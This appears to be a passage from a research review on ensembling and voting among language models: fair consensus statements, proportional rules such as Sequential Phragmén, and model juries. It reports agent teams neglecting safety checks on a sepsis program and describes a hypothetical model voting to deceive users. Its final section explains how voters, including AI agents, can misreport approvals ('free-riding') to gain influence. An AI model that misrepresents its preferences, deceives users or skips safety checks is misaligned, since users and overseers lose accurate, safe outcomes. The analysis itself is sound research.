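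Merging models at every token can greatly reduce accuracy. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.8% and 72.4% on their own. A standard ensemble that merged them at every token scored 59.6%. When Yun and colleagues merged them only where the models disagreed and their token boundaries matched, the score rose to 77.4%. These are small models, but newer ones could have the same problem if they split text into tokens differently.

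*Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) lets each model keep its own tokens and requires only that the resulting texts match. If one model has written "tokenization" and another only "tokeniz", the first waits while the second catches up. At each step, the algorithm tries pairs of tokens in order of their combined score until it finds two that fit the same text.

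This often produced better translations than either model alone. But Wicks and colleagues chose translation because they expected the models to agree early and often. The search takes longer when the models' probabilities differ more, so models with opposing political instructions would be much harder to combine.

A more direct solution is to have the models vote on whole words. In *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) have each model continue until it has completed a word, number or punctuation mark. The word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Two models can then propose the same word even if one splits "Llama" into "Lla" and "ma" and the other splits it into "Ll" and "ama". Hao and colleagues report that about 90% of common English words are single tokens, so voting on whole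 words adds little computation. For the same reason, it does little to stop models from overruling one another in mid-sentence.

The rest of their method would be unsuitable for proportional voting. At every step it removes models whose probabilities are far from the others', on the principle that wrong answers vary more than right ones. This raised the average score on four mathematics tests to 83.4%, compared with 82.1% for the best single model. When drafting a compromise document, the same filter would exclude a committee member for holding an unusual view.

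Many of Peters's uses do not need different tokenisers. The models for different tools or committee members can be copies of one language model with different prompts. Chan and colleagues built several ensembles this way and could merge them token by token without any conversion, because the copies divide words in the same way. However, the copies might share the original model's biases.

### Cost

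Peters estimates that an ensemble of n models costs at least n times as much to run as a single model. It can cost far more if the developer uses the models through a company's online service, since each round of voting may require sending the whole text again.

Sampling avoids most of this computation because only the model drawn for a token has to calculate probabilities. When a model is drawn again, it processes the tokens it missed in a single pass. In one test with three models, Fu and colleagues generated 46 tokens per second this way, compared with 17 when all three models ran in turn and 55 for a single model. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary averaging. This method does not work for greedy decoding, which needs the whole average to find the top token. Peters's proposal can't use it either, because a vote needs every model's approvals.

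The method of Yun and colleagues is a better starting point for voting. One model drafts five tokens and the others check them in a single pass, which made the ensemble nearly as fast as one model. A voting system could accept the drafted tokens that come before the first one some model does not approve, and hold a vote at that position. It would have to drop one of the method's shortcuts, accepting any token whose average probability is above one half. With the weights in the travel example, the full stop has an average probability of 60.5%, so the software would accept it without a vote even when it was the emoji model's turn to win.

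For simple matters of style, sampling may be good enough. It takes little more computation than running a single model and gives each model its share on average. Voting seems worth the extra computation mainly when there are many models with overlapping preferences, or when the text is too short for the random choices to even out.

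## Fairness guarantees for whole texts

A model can get its share of the tokens and still have little effect on what a text says. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Carter Blair and Kate Larson, October 2025) instead proposes working out how much each person would like each complete text, choosing fairly among the texts, and only then writing the chosen one token by token.

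Having one language model merge everybody's opinions would be simpler, but Lazar and Manuali object to opaque procedures of this kind, and the result may underrepresent minorities. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

### Texts as paths through a tree

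Blair and Larson treat writing as a path through a tree. Each branch adds a token, and each path from the root to an end marker is a complete text. A base language model proposes a few likely tokens at every point, which keeps the tree finite. Each person also has a model of their own, which can be the same language model with that person's opinion in its prompt. The person's utility for a text x with tokens a_1 to a_L is the probability that their model would write it:

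u_i(x) = π_i(a_1) × π_i(a_2 | a_1) × ... × π_i(a_L | a_1, ..., a_(L−1))

where π_i is the probability that person i's model gives a token after the text so far.

Suppose a cyclist and a shopkeeper need a joint statement about Mill Road, and the tree contains three texts. (The zeros stand for tiny probabilities.)

| Text | Cyclist's utility | Shopkeeper's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Close Mill Road permanently | 0.6 | 0 |
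| Close Mill Road on Sundays | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Keep Mill Road open | 0 | 0.5 |

### A lottery that no group can improve on

Blair and Larson first look for a fair lottery over the texts. If p(x) is the chance of drawing text x, person i's expected utility is u_i·p, the sum of p(x)u_i(x) over all texts. They choose the lottery that maximises

log(u_1·p) + log(u_2·p) + ... + log(u_n·p).

Maximising the sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected utilities is the same as maximising the product of those utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. The logarithm makes each further gain count for less, much as the falling weights do in PAV.

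In the example, the best lottery never draws "Keep Mill Road open". If it draws permanent closure with probability q and Sunday closure otherwise, the cyclist expects 0.2 + 0.4q and the shopkeeper 0.4(1 − q). The product of these two values is highest at q = 1/4, where both expect 0.3.

This lottery is in the core, a standard of fairness from game theory. A group S has a claim to |S|/n of the probability, so half the people may decide what happens half the time. A lottery p is in the core if there is no group S and alternative lottery p′ for which

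(|S|/n) × (u_i·p′) ≥ u_i·p for every member of S, with a strict inequality for at least one.

With half the probability, the cyclist alone could secure 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is no improvement. The shopkeeper alone could secure only 0.25. Together they cannot do better either, because no text has a total utility above 0.6.

The general proof starts by moving a little probability to some text x. This changes the sum of logarithms in proportion to the sum over all n people of (u_i(x)/(u_i·p) − 1). At the maximum this cannot be positive, so the ratios u_i(x)/(u_i·p) add up to at most n for every text, and therefore for every alternative lottery. If a group S controls only |S|/n of the probability, its members' ratios are multiplied by |S|/n and add up to at most |S|. They therefore average at most 1, so no member can gain unless another loses.

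The guarantee depends on using these probabilities as utilities, which is questionable. Every extra token lowers the product, so a longer text scores worse even if the person likes it just as much. Five more tokens with a probability of 80% each would cut a text's utility by two-thirds. The core can also be defined differently. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines one by people's share in the decision instead of their utility, and shows that a lottery maximising ordinary Nash welfare can fall outside that core.

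### Turning the lottery into a token-by-token policy

To write a text from the best lottery, the software doesn't have to draw the whole text at once. After the partial text s, it picks the next token a with probability

(total probability of texts that begin with s followed by a) / (total probability of texts that begin with s).

For Mill Road, the first token is always "Close". After "Close Mill Road", the next token is "permanently" with probability 1/4 and "on" with probability 3/4, and "on" always leads to "Sundays". Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives that text's probability in the lottery, so the token-by-token policy is also in the core. It never joins the start of one side's sentence to the end of the other's, which can happen with a fresh vote on every token.

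However, the fairness exists only before the draw. A quarter of the time, the draw selects permanent closure, which gives the shopkeeper a utility of zero. As with random dictatorship, this matters less over many statements than for a single binding document.

Blair and Larson compared policies on small artificial trees with three branches at each point and a depth of four, giving 81 texts. For each policy, they calculated the largest factor by which any group could raise its members' utilities using only its own share of the probability. For the Nash lottery the factor was always 1, so no group could improve its position. As the simulated people's preferences grew more extreme, the factor became high for a policy that picked the text with the highest total utility, and it rose steadily for one that picked texts at random. The preferences came from random vectors instead of language models,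 so the test confirms the theorem but doesn't show that people would find the results fair.

The number of texts grows too fast for this method to work on realistic trees. Three branches at each of 40 tokens give about 10^19 texts. Blair and Larson suggest adding tokens in blocks, so that four blocks of ten tokens, with three options for each block, again give 81 texts. The lottery is then in the core, but only relative to the texts that remain. They compare this to judging an election by the candidates who ran.

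This restriction can reduce Nash welfare by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose two people both have a utility of 0.9 for one text and 0.01 for another, and grouping the tokens removes the first text. Nash welfare falls from 0.81 to 0.0001, and the ratio grows without limit as the utility of the second text approaches zero. Allowing more texts never lowers the best Nash welfare, so the software can keep enlarging the tree while time remains. But whoever chooses the base model and the blocks still decides which texts can win.

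### One text for the least satisfied person

Most committees need one text, not a lottery. For this case Blair and Larson change the aim and look for the text that is best for the person who likes it least:

maximise over texts x: the smallest value of log u_i(x) over all people i.

They argue that a consensus statement should be agreeable to everyone. That is a reasonable aim, but it isn't proportionality, because it ignores how many people are on each side. In the Mill Road case, the worst-off rule always chooses Sunday closure. This gives the cyclist a utility of 0.2, less than the 0.3 that half the probability would secure. With nine such cyclists and one shopkeeper, the Nash lottery shifts to permanent closure 85% of the time and Sunday closure 15%, but the worst-off rule still chooses Sunday closure.

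Checking every text is again impossible, so Blair and Larson use two kinds of search. Finite lookahead tries every continuation of up to a few tokens, picks the one best for the worst-off person, adds only its first token and repeats. Looking ahead helps avoid bland wording, because a sentence that starts controversially may become acceptable once a qualification follows. Beam search repeatedly extends several partial texts and keeps only the best few. Neither search is guaranteed to find the best text, and Blair and Larson do not prove any fairness guarantee for the single-text case.

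### The comparison with the Habermas Machine

The best-known system for writing consensus statements is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains, one language model drafts statements from the participants' opinions and another predicts how each participant would rank them. A simulated election picks a winner, the participants criticise it, the system drafts revisions, and the participants rank those. The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

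Blair and Larson took three questions from the Habermas Machine data, each with the written opinions of four or five people. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, both to write the statements and to represent the people. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the worst-off person, where lower is better. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person's model gives the statement's tokens.

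| Method | Worst-case perplexity | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, four texts kept | 2.87 | 35% |
| Lookahead, four tokens | 4.18 | 24% |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 | 16% |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt with Llama | 9.67 | 10% |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 | 6% |

The searches had a large built-in advantage because they looked for texts that score well on nearly the same measure as the evaluation used. The best-of-four method also chose its draft by this measure, but the Habermas Machine did not. The Habermas Machine's original statements also came from a different model, Chinchilla, so Llama may have assigned their wording a low probability whatever the content.

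Another experiment, in the paper's appendix, shows how much the results depend on the scorer. Gemma 2 9B, another small model, wrote statements on five questions. Blair and Larson then scored them with Gemma, with Llama, and with GPT-4.1, which ranked six statements from each person's point of view. The last column gives the average of the worst rank any person gave.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
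|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search does better than the best of five drafts when Gemma is the scorer but worse when Llama is. GPT-4.1 ranked beam search only slightly above the Habermas Machine and lookahead slightly below it. Writing 50 drafts and keeping the best was the strongest method on all three measures, and it doesn't require searching the tree.

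It is also unclear how well these perplexities reflect what people think. Blair and Larson compared the models' probabilities with 42 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the models received more of each person's written opinion, but Blair and Larson call it "still somewhat low" even with the full text.

When asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two of the five participants said yes. Beam search had by far the best average score on this question, even though its statement printed in the paper begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Low perplexity may partly reflect short, fluent, predictable wording. The results are weak evidence that the least satisfied person would prefer the text, though they are good evidence that searching the tree can improve a chosen score.

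### A proportional guarantee for one text

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) takes group size into account when choosing a single text. It uses the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of other statements, and that set makes up more than 70% of the possible statements. A larger group needs a smaller set. The guarantee protects groups from the statements they like least, in proportion to their size, but does not entitle them to any of the content.

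A simple procedure meets it. A language model writes several statements, then randomly chosen voters each strike out their least favorite of those remaining until one is left. Suppose nine voters reduce ten statements to one. Any three of them have struck out three statements, and each voter liked the one they struck out less than the winner. So all three could prefer at most six statements to the winner, and they would need seven to block it.

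Chooi and colleagues point out that the Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze rule, which follows pairwise majorities and can therefore override a minority. They tested several rules with GPT-5 mini playing 100 voters with different backgrounds. Each rule had data on only 20 voters and 20 statements. They scored the chosen statement by how much stricter the blocking condition would have to be before no group could block it, so lower scores are better. On abortion, the average score was 0.08 percentage points for a veto rule, 1.1 for Schulze, 6.1 for a random statement and 8.7 for the statement that the most voters ranked first.

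Asking a language model to write the compromise itself worked nearly as well for the mixed population, but much less well for a population of conservatives, where it sometimes did worse than picking a statement at random. The veto rule remained reliable, but its guarantee depends on which statements the language model tends to write. If almost none of them suit a minority, the power to veto does little to protect that minority.

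### A slate with room for disagreement

If people disagree deeply, a single text may have to be vague. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) produce a slate of k statements instead of one shared text. They assign each of the n people to one of the statements, which may contradict one another.

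Their standard is balanced justified representation. A slate of k statements for n people meets it if each person can be assigned to a statement so that every statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down, and no group has a justified complaint. A group of at least n/k people has a justified complaint if, for some rating level θ, they would all rate some possible statement at θ or higher but each rates their assigned statement below θ. A large group gets several statements, because each statement can take only n/k people.

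The method builds the slate one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements, it searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, removes the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats with the rest.

To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or higher. Just before the method first removes one of them, all 20 are still present, so it could choose that statement. The statement it does choose must therefore have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5, and the person it removes would rate it at 5 or higher. The proof assumes that a language model can find the best statement and predict ratings perfectly. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

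Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They built five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents and showed them to another 100. Three statements were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one favoured legal abortion in hardship cases along with measures to make it rarer. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement. Of the 100 participants, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and the average rating was 5.31.

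These ratings come from real people, so they are stronger evidence than the perplexity scores. But the method's advantage over a simple prompt was small. When GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from all the opinions, the average rating was 5.15 and 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that would all have rated a statement from the other slate above their own. The largest such group had five people for the new method and nine for the simple prompt, both far below the 20 needed for a violation. A full test would have to consider every possible statement.

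*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) divides up the length of the slate instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the majority's view should fill 90% of the words. Without the balanced assignment, the slate could give each view one statement of the same length, which would make the views look equally common.

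Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green in Kentucky. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled exposed a violation in PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 68% for four simpler methods. No people rated the slates; GPT-4o estimated the ratings. It used a different prompt from the one PROSE uses to choose statements, because PROSE's own predictions would have favoured PROSE. The two sets of estimates agreed only weakly, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to people's views.

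PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per slate, too long for a chatbot's reply. For chatbots, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*. They use a cheap model to predict the views of perhaps 1,000 simulated people, then select about ten of them to answer the user's question, so that large groups with similar views get a proportional number of places. In tests on political questions and personal advice, their selections met this guarantee more often than random selection or ordinary clustering, but less often as the number of places grew from three to ten. They leave open how to combine the selected answers into one reply.

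## Teams of language models that vote on answers and actions

A consensus statement has no single correct wording, so a method for choosing one has to determine how much influence each person gets. Most teams of language models, by contrast, vote to find a correct answer. The case for proportional voting is weaker there, because getting a fact wrong and losing the vote is no reason for a model to win the next one. The case is stronger when models with different moral priorities have to choose what to do.

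### When the majority is right

The usual argument for majority voting on facts is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, M, choose between two answers, and each independently picks the correct one with probability p. The majority is then correct with probability

sum of C(M, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(M − k), for k from (M + 1)/2 to M,

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. If p is more than one half, this approaches 1 as M grows. For p = 0.7, three voters are right 78% of the time and eleven are right 92% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists what the theorem assumes: the voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and there are exactly two options.

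Questions for language models often have more than two possible answers. A common method is to ask one model the same question many times and take its most frequent answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, give a bound for this case. If the correct answer has probability p_1 in each sample and every other answer k has a lower probability p_k, then N samples choose the correct answer with probability at least

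1 − sum of exp(−N(√p_1 − √p_k)²), over all wrong answers k.

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and 100 samples, the lower bound is 1 − 0.079 − 0.001 = 0.92, and the exact figure is about 0.99. The correct answer doesn't need a probability above one half, as long as it is the most likely one.

If the most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make the error more likely. Suppose the correct answer is the one with probability 0.3. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but the most frequent answer among 100 samples is right at most 8% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that, as the number of samples grows, accuracy on a whole test approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

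A model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that its answer to a hard question is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs that drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, self-agreement was high in 77% of the results, and 48% of those were wrong.

### Elections among copies of one model

*An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) reviewed 52 systems in which language models work together. Most either let one model decide or chose the answer with the most votes. It then compared ten decision methods on three multiple-choice tests. For each of eight models, ten copies ranked the possible answers to every question.

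Compared with using the ranking of one randomly chosen copy, plurality voting (counting only first choices) raised GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.6% to 82.5%. The Borda count and four other ranking rules all reached 81.9%. GPT-3.5 rose from 60.8% to 65.9%, but the large open model Qwen 1.5 110B rose only from 72.8% to 72.9%. Voting therefore helped some models much more than others, while the choice of ranking rule made little difference. Part of GPT-4's gain may have come from the ballot format, because even a single copy did much better when it scored the options instead of ranking them.

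Voting also protected the teams against faulty members. Most rules kept their accuracy until about four of the ten copies were voting at random. A system in which one copy read the others' votes and then decided alone failed much sooner.

These models are now several generations old, and no team mixed different models. Zhao and colleagues compared plurality voting with following one randomly chosen copy, and plurality voting did better in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and test. Following a random copy is random dictatorship, which is proportional on average, so this is close to a test of majoritarian against proportional voting on facts, though Zhao and colleagues do not describe it that way.

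Some teams have their members discuss the question before they vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether the discussion helps, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a simple vote without debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. About half of Qwen's gain from voting came from simple arithmetic questions.

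Choi and colleagues also explain why debate might add so little. In their theory, a model's belief is a tally of the possible answers, and each answer it reads adds one to the tally. If each of five copies starts with three for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, it will on average read three correct answers and two wrong ones. Its tally is then six to four, so its belief in the correct answer is still 60%. Debate can move a particular team either way, but on average it doesn't help. The theory does not account for a model changing its answer because another's argument is better, which may matter more with stronger models. Results also depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

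### Councils of different models

Models from different companies might seem closer to Condorcet's independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as correct. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

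independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

Other studies also found that a vote among models can score below the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On a hard test, the trios' votes scored on average 10 points below their best member, because two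 weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally good, votes among three different models beat votes among three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

Comparing a vote with the best member is a demanding test, since people may not know in advance which model will be best. Voting is still reasonable when they don't know, or when the voters make different mistakes. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at council meetings three times, with different examples or context each time. The three versions scored 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%, and their majority vote scored 87.7%. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were unique to that version.

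### Does voting reduce hallucinations?

Voting may help if models that are wrong tend to be wrong in different ways. Peters gives another reason to hope it would help, as a possibility to test, which is that models that know the correct answer may be more confident in it.

The evidence for the confidence argument is mixed. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which weighting votes by the models' stated confidence, corrected for bias, worked slightly better than an unweighted vote. But Ding found that models can give the same wrong answer very consistently.

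The argument that models give different answers when they are wrong looks weaker than it did in 2024. Besides the Colombian result, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so improving the models' accuracy may not solve the problem.

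Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because they offer fewer possible wrong answers than free text does. Chen asked the same 79 science questions in both formats. At least one model was right on every multiple-choice question, but all the models were wrong on ten of the open-ended ones. Voting could not have picked a correct answer to those ten, though we can't tell from this result whether the models made the same mistake.

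Voting probably removes many fabrications that only one model produces, such as an invented citation, but leaves the misconceptions that models share. None of these studies measured hallucinations in long texts written by a voting ensemble, so Peters's hypothesis still needs a direct test.

### Proportional voting on questions of fact

Random mistakes by individual models would do little damage under Sequential Phragmén. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that with 20 independent models that are each right 90% of the time, at least two vote for each side on about 61% of questions, although the majority is almost always right. Two dissenters would hardly ever win, because a dissenter usually agrees with the majority on the next question, and this evens out the loads, as it does with agreed tokens.

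Sequential Phragmén makes a team less accurate when a group of its models keeps making the same mistake. If three out of ten models rely on a repealed version of a law, the team gets three out of ten questions about that law wrong.

The same mechanism helps when the majority is mistaken. Suppose one model out of five specialises in tax law and the other four share an outdated view of it. Over 20 consecutive tax questions, the specialist's answer never wins under majority vote but wins four times under Sequential Phragmén. However, the rule picks those four questions because it is the specialist's turn, and the other 16 answers are still wrong.

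Weighting the votes by each model's track record on the subject would be better. When errors are independent and two answers are equally likely in advance, the ideal weight for a model with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A specialist that is right on 95% of tax questions gets a weight of 2.94. Four generalists that are right on 60% get 0.41 each, or 1.62 together, so the specialist outvotes them even when all four agree. On history, where the specialist might score 60% and the generalists 90%, the weights favour the generalists.

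This works only if past results show which models are likely to be right. Kohli found that weighting by accuracy, and a more elaborate statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. Chen tested four systems that chose a model for each question. The best gained only 9% of what a perfect chooser would have gained, a result within the range of chance. When the leading models disagreed, the questions gave little indication of which would be right. A clear specialism such as tax law should be easier to recognise than small differences between general-purpose models.

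Proportional voting could be more useful earlier, when a team is choosing which ideas to check. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, so the correct answer was nearly always available. Suppose programmers let ten models choose the next ten tests for faulty software. Seven models vote to test the database and three vote to test the network. A majority vote would assign all ten tests to the database, while a proportional rule would assign three to the network. If the three models are wrong, the team wastes three tests, but its final answer can still be right.

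### Actions that depend on values

Peters also suggests that AI agents taking high-stakes actions could consult models tuned to different ethical frameworks and use a proportional rule to represent each framework. When a charity makes grants, for example, one model might favour saving the most lives for the money, and another might favour helping the people who are worst off, even when that costs more. If the models had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and always disagreed, Sequential Phragmén would follow the first model on 60 of 100 equal grants and the second on 40. Whether moral views should have influence in proportion to a weight is a separate question.

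The votes would be easy to collect. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) includes a prompt for asking an agent which of several proposed solutions it approves. The agent's answer is the kind of ballot that Sequential Phragmén needs.

The method works poorly when a framework forbids something outright. Suppose a model with a weight of 0.9 always votes against deceiving users, while a model with a weight of 0.1 votes for it when a lie would help the user. A proportional rule would have the agent lie in about one in ten of the cases where they disagree. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong would not see this as getting 90% of what they want. A developer could remove forbidden actions before the vote, but would then have to decide which prohibitions to treat this way.

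No published experiment seems to have tested this use. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field needed a benchmark for how well a decision represents preferences, since the usual tests all have correct answers. Two recent studies of AI agents come closer to testing it because their tasks involve conflicting goals.

### Two studies of agent teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. It follows earlier work by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the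 agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

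The teams' programs were less safe largely because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

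Srinivasan and colleagues did not test any voting rule. All the agents in a team used the same model and had the same goal, so there was no minority with different values to represent. Voting would not have solved the main problem, because agents can vote on a danger only after one of them has looked for it and raised it.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies teams in which each agent works for a different person, which is much closer to the setting that proportional rules assume. In its 77 scenarios, people compete for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study compares these teams to a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone.

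The coordinator did better in all four environments. When researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, while the coordinator completed 64%. Larger teams were often passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

In another environment, personal assistants placed a group order or made a group booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message reached its working context in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams met the request 73% of the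 time, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the block.

Paliskara and colleagues did not test any voting rule either, proportional or not. A formal vote might help with some of these failures, because the software would collect every agent's approvals before acting, so no agent could stay silent or finish the order early. But proportionality would not protect the user with the special request, because one person's share of a single order rounds down to zero. Some of the requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication, and those should not have to wait for a turn.

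The shared computing budget would be a better place to try a proportional rule. Each block of computing time could be a round, with every researcher's agent approving the jobs it wants to run. The study's main measure is the total value of completed work, which a proportional rule might lower by giving time to less important jobs. It also measures how evenly the benefits are spread, with the Jain index:

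(x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_n)² / (n · (x_1² + x_2² + ... + x_n²)),

where x_i is how much of their goal user i achieves. For four users, it is 1 if all do equally well and 0.25 if only one achieves anything. A useful experiment would compare Sequential Phragmén, a majority vote and the coordinator on both measures over many nights, with the same researchers each time.

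## Misreporting preferences to gain influence

An agent that votes on how to share a computing budget can sometimes win more rounds by hiding what it approves. Proportional rules favour voters who have won little so far, so a voter can gain influence by appearing less satisfied than it is. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, study a simple way to do this, which they call free-riding, where a voter withholds approval from an alternative that will win anyway.

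### Free-riding

Borodin and Lueger give an example under Sequential Phragmén with three voters and two rounds. All three voters approve *a* in round 1, and each wants a different alternative in round 2. If everyone is honest, they share the load for *a* equally. If voter 3 pretends to approve only *b* in round 1, *a* still wins, but voters 1 and 2 carry the whole load.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
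|---|---|---|---|
| Load after round 1, all honest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Level if this voter wins round 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Load after round 1, voter 3 free-rides | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Level if this voter wins round 2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |

Honest voting leads to a three-way tie in round 2, while free-riding gives voter 3 a certain win.

The gains can add up. Suppose 300 rounds alternate between ones where the three voters agree and ones where they all differ. With honest voting, each voter wins about 50 of the 150 contested rounds. If voter 3 opposes every agreed winner, voters 1 and 2 carry the load for all 150 agreed rounds. The rule keeps the three loads roughly equal, at about 100 each, so voter 3 wins about 100 contested rounds. An auditor would notice nothing, because voter 3's reported votes approve only a third of the decisions.

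Lackner and colleagues prove that voters can benefit from free-riding under every rule in two large families, except the rule that simply counts approvals, where no round affects another. One family consists of PAV and related rules. The rules in the other rank voters by satisfaction and can give more weight to the least satisfied.

Free-riding can also backfire. Lackner and colleagues show this for versions of PAV that decide one round at a time, and it can happen under Sequential Phragmén too. Suppose six voters all approve the same alternative in round 1. In round 2, voters 1, 2 and 3 approve one alternative and voters 4, 5 and 6 approve another, and the tie-break favours the second group. In round 3, voters 1 and 2 approve one alternative and voters 4 and 5 another. In round 4, voters 1 and 3 approve one alternative and voters 5 and 6 another. In rounds 3 and 4, each remaining voter approves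 an alternative that nobody else does. The table shows the levels for voter 1's side and the rival side. The side with the lower level wins.

| Round | Voter 1 honest: own side | Voter 1 honest: rivals | Voter 1 free-rides in round 1: own side | Voter 1 free-rides in round 1: rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

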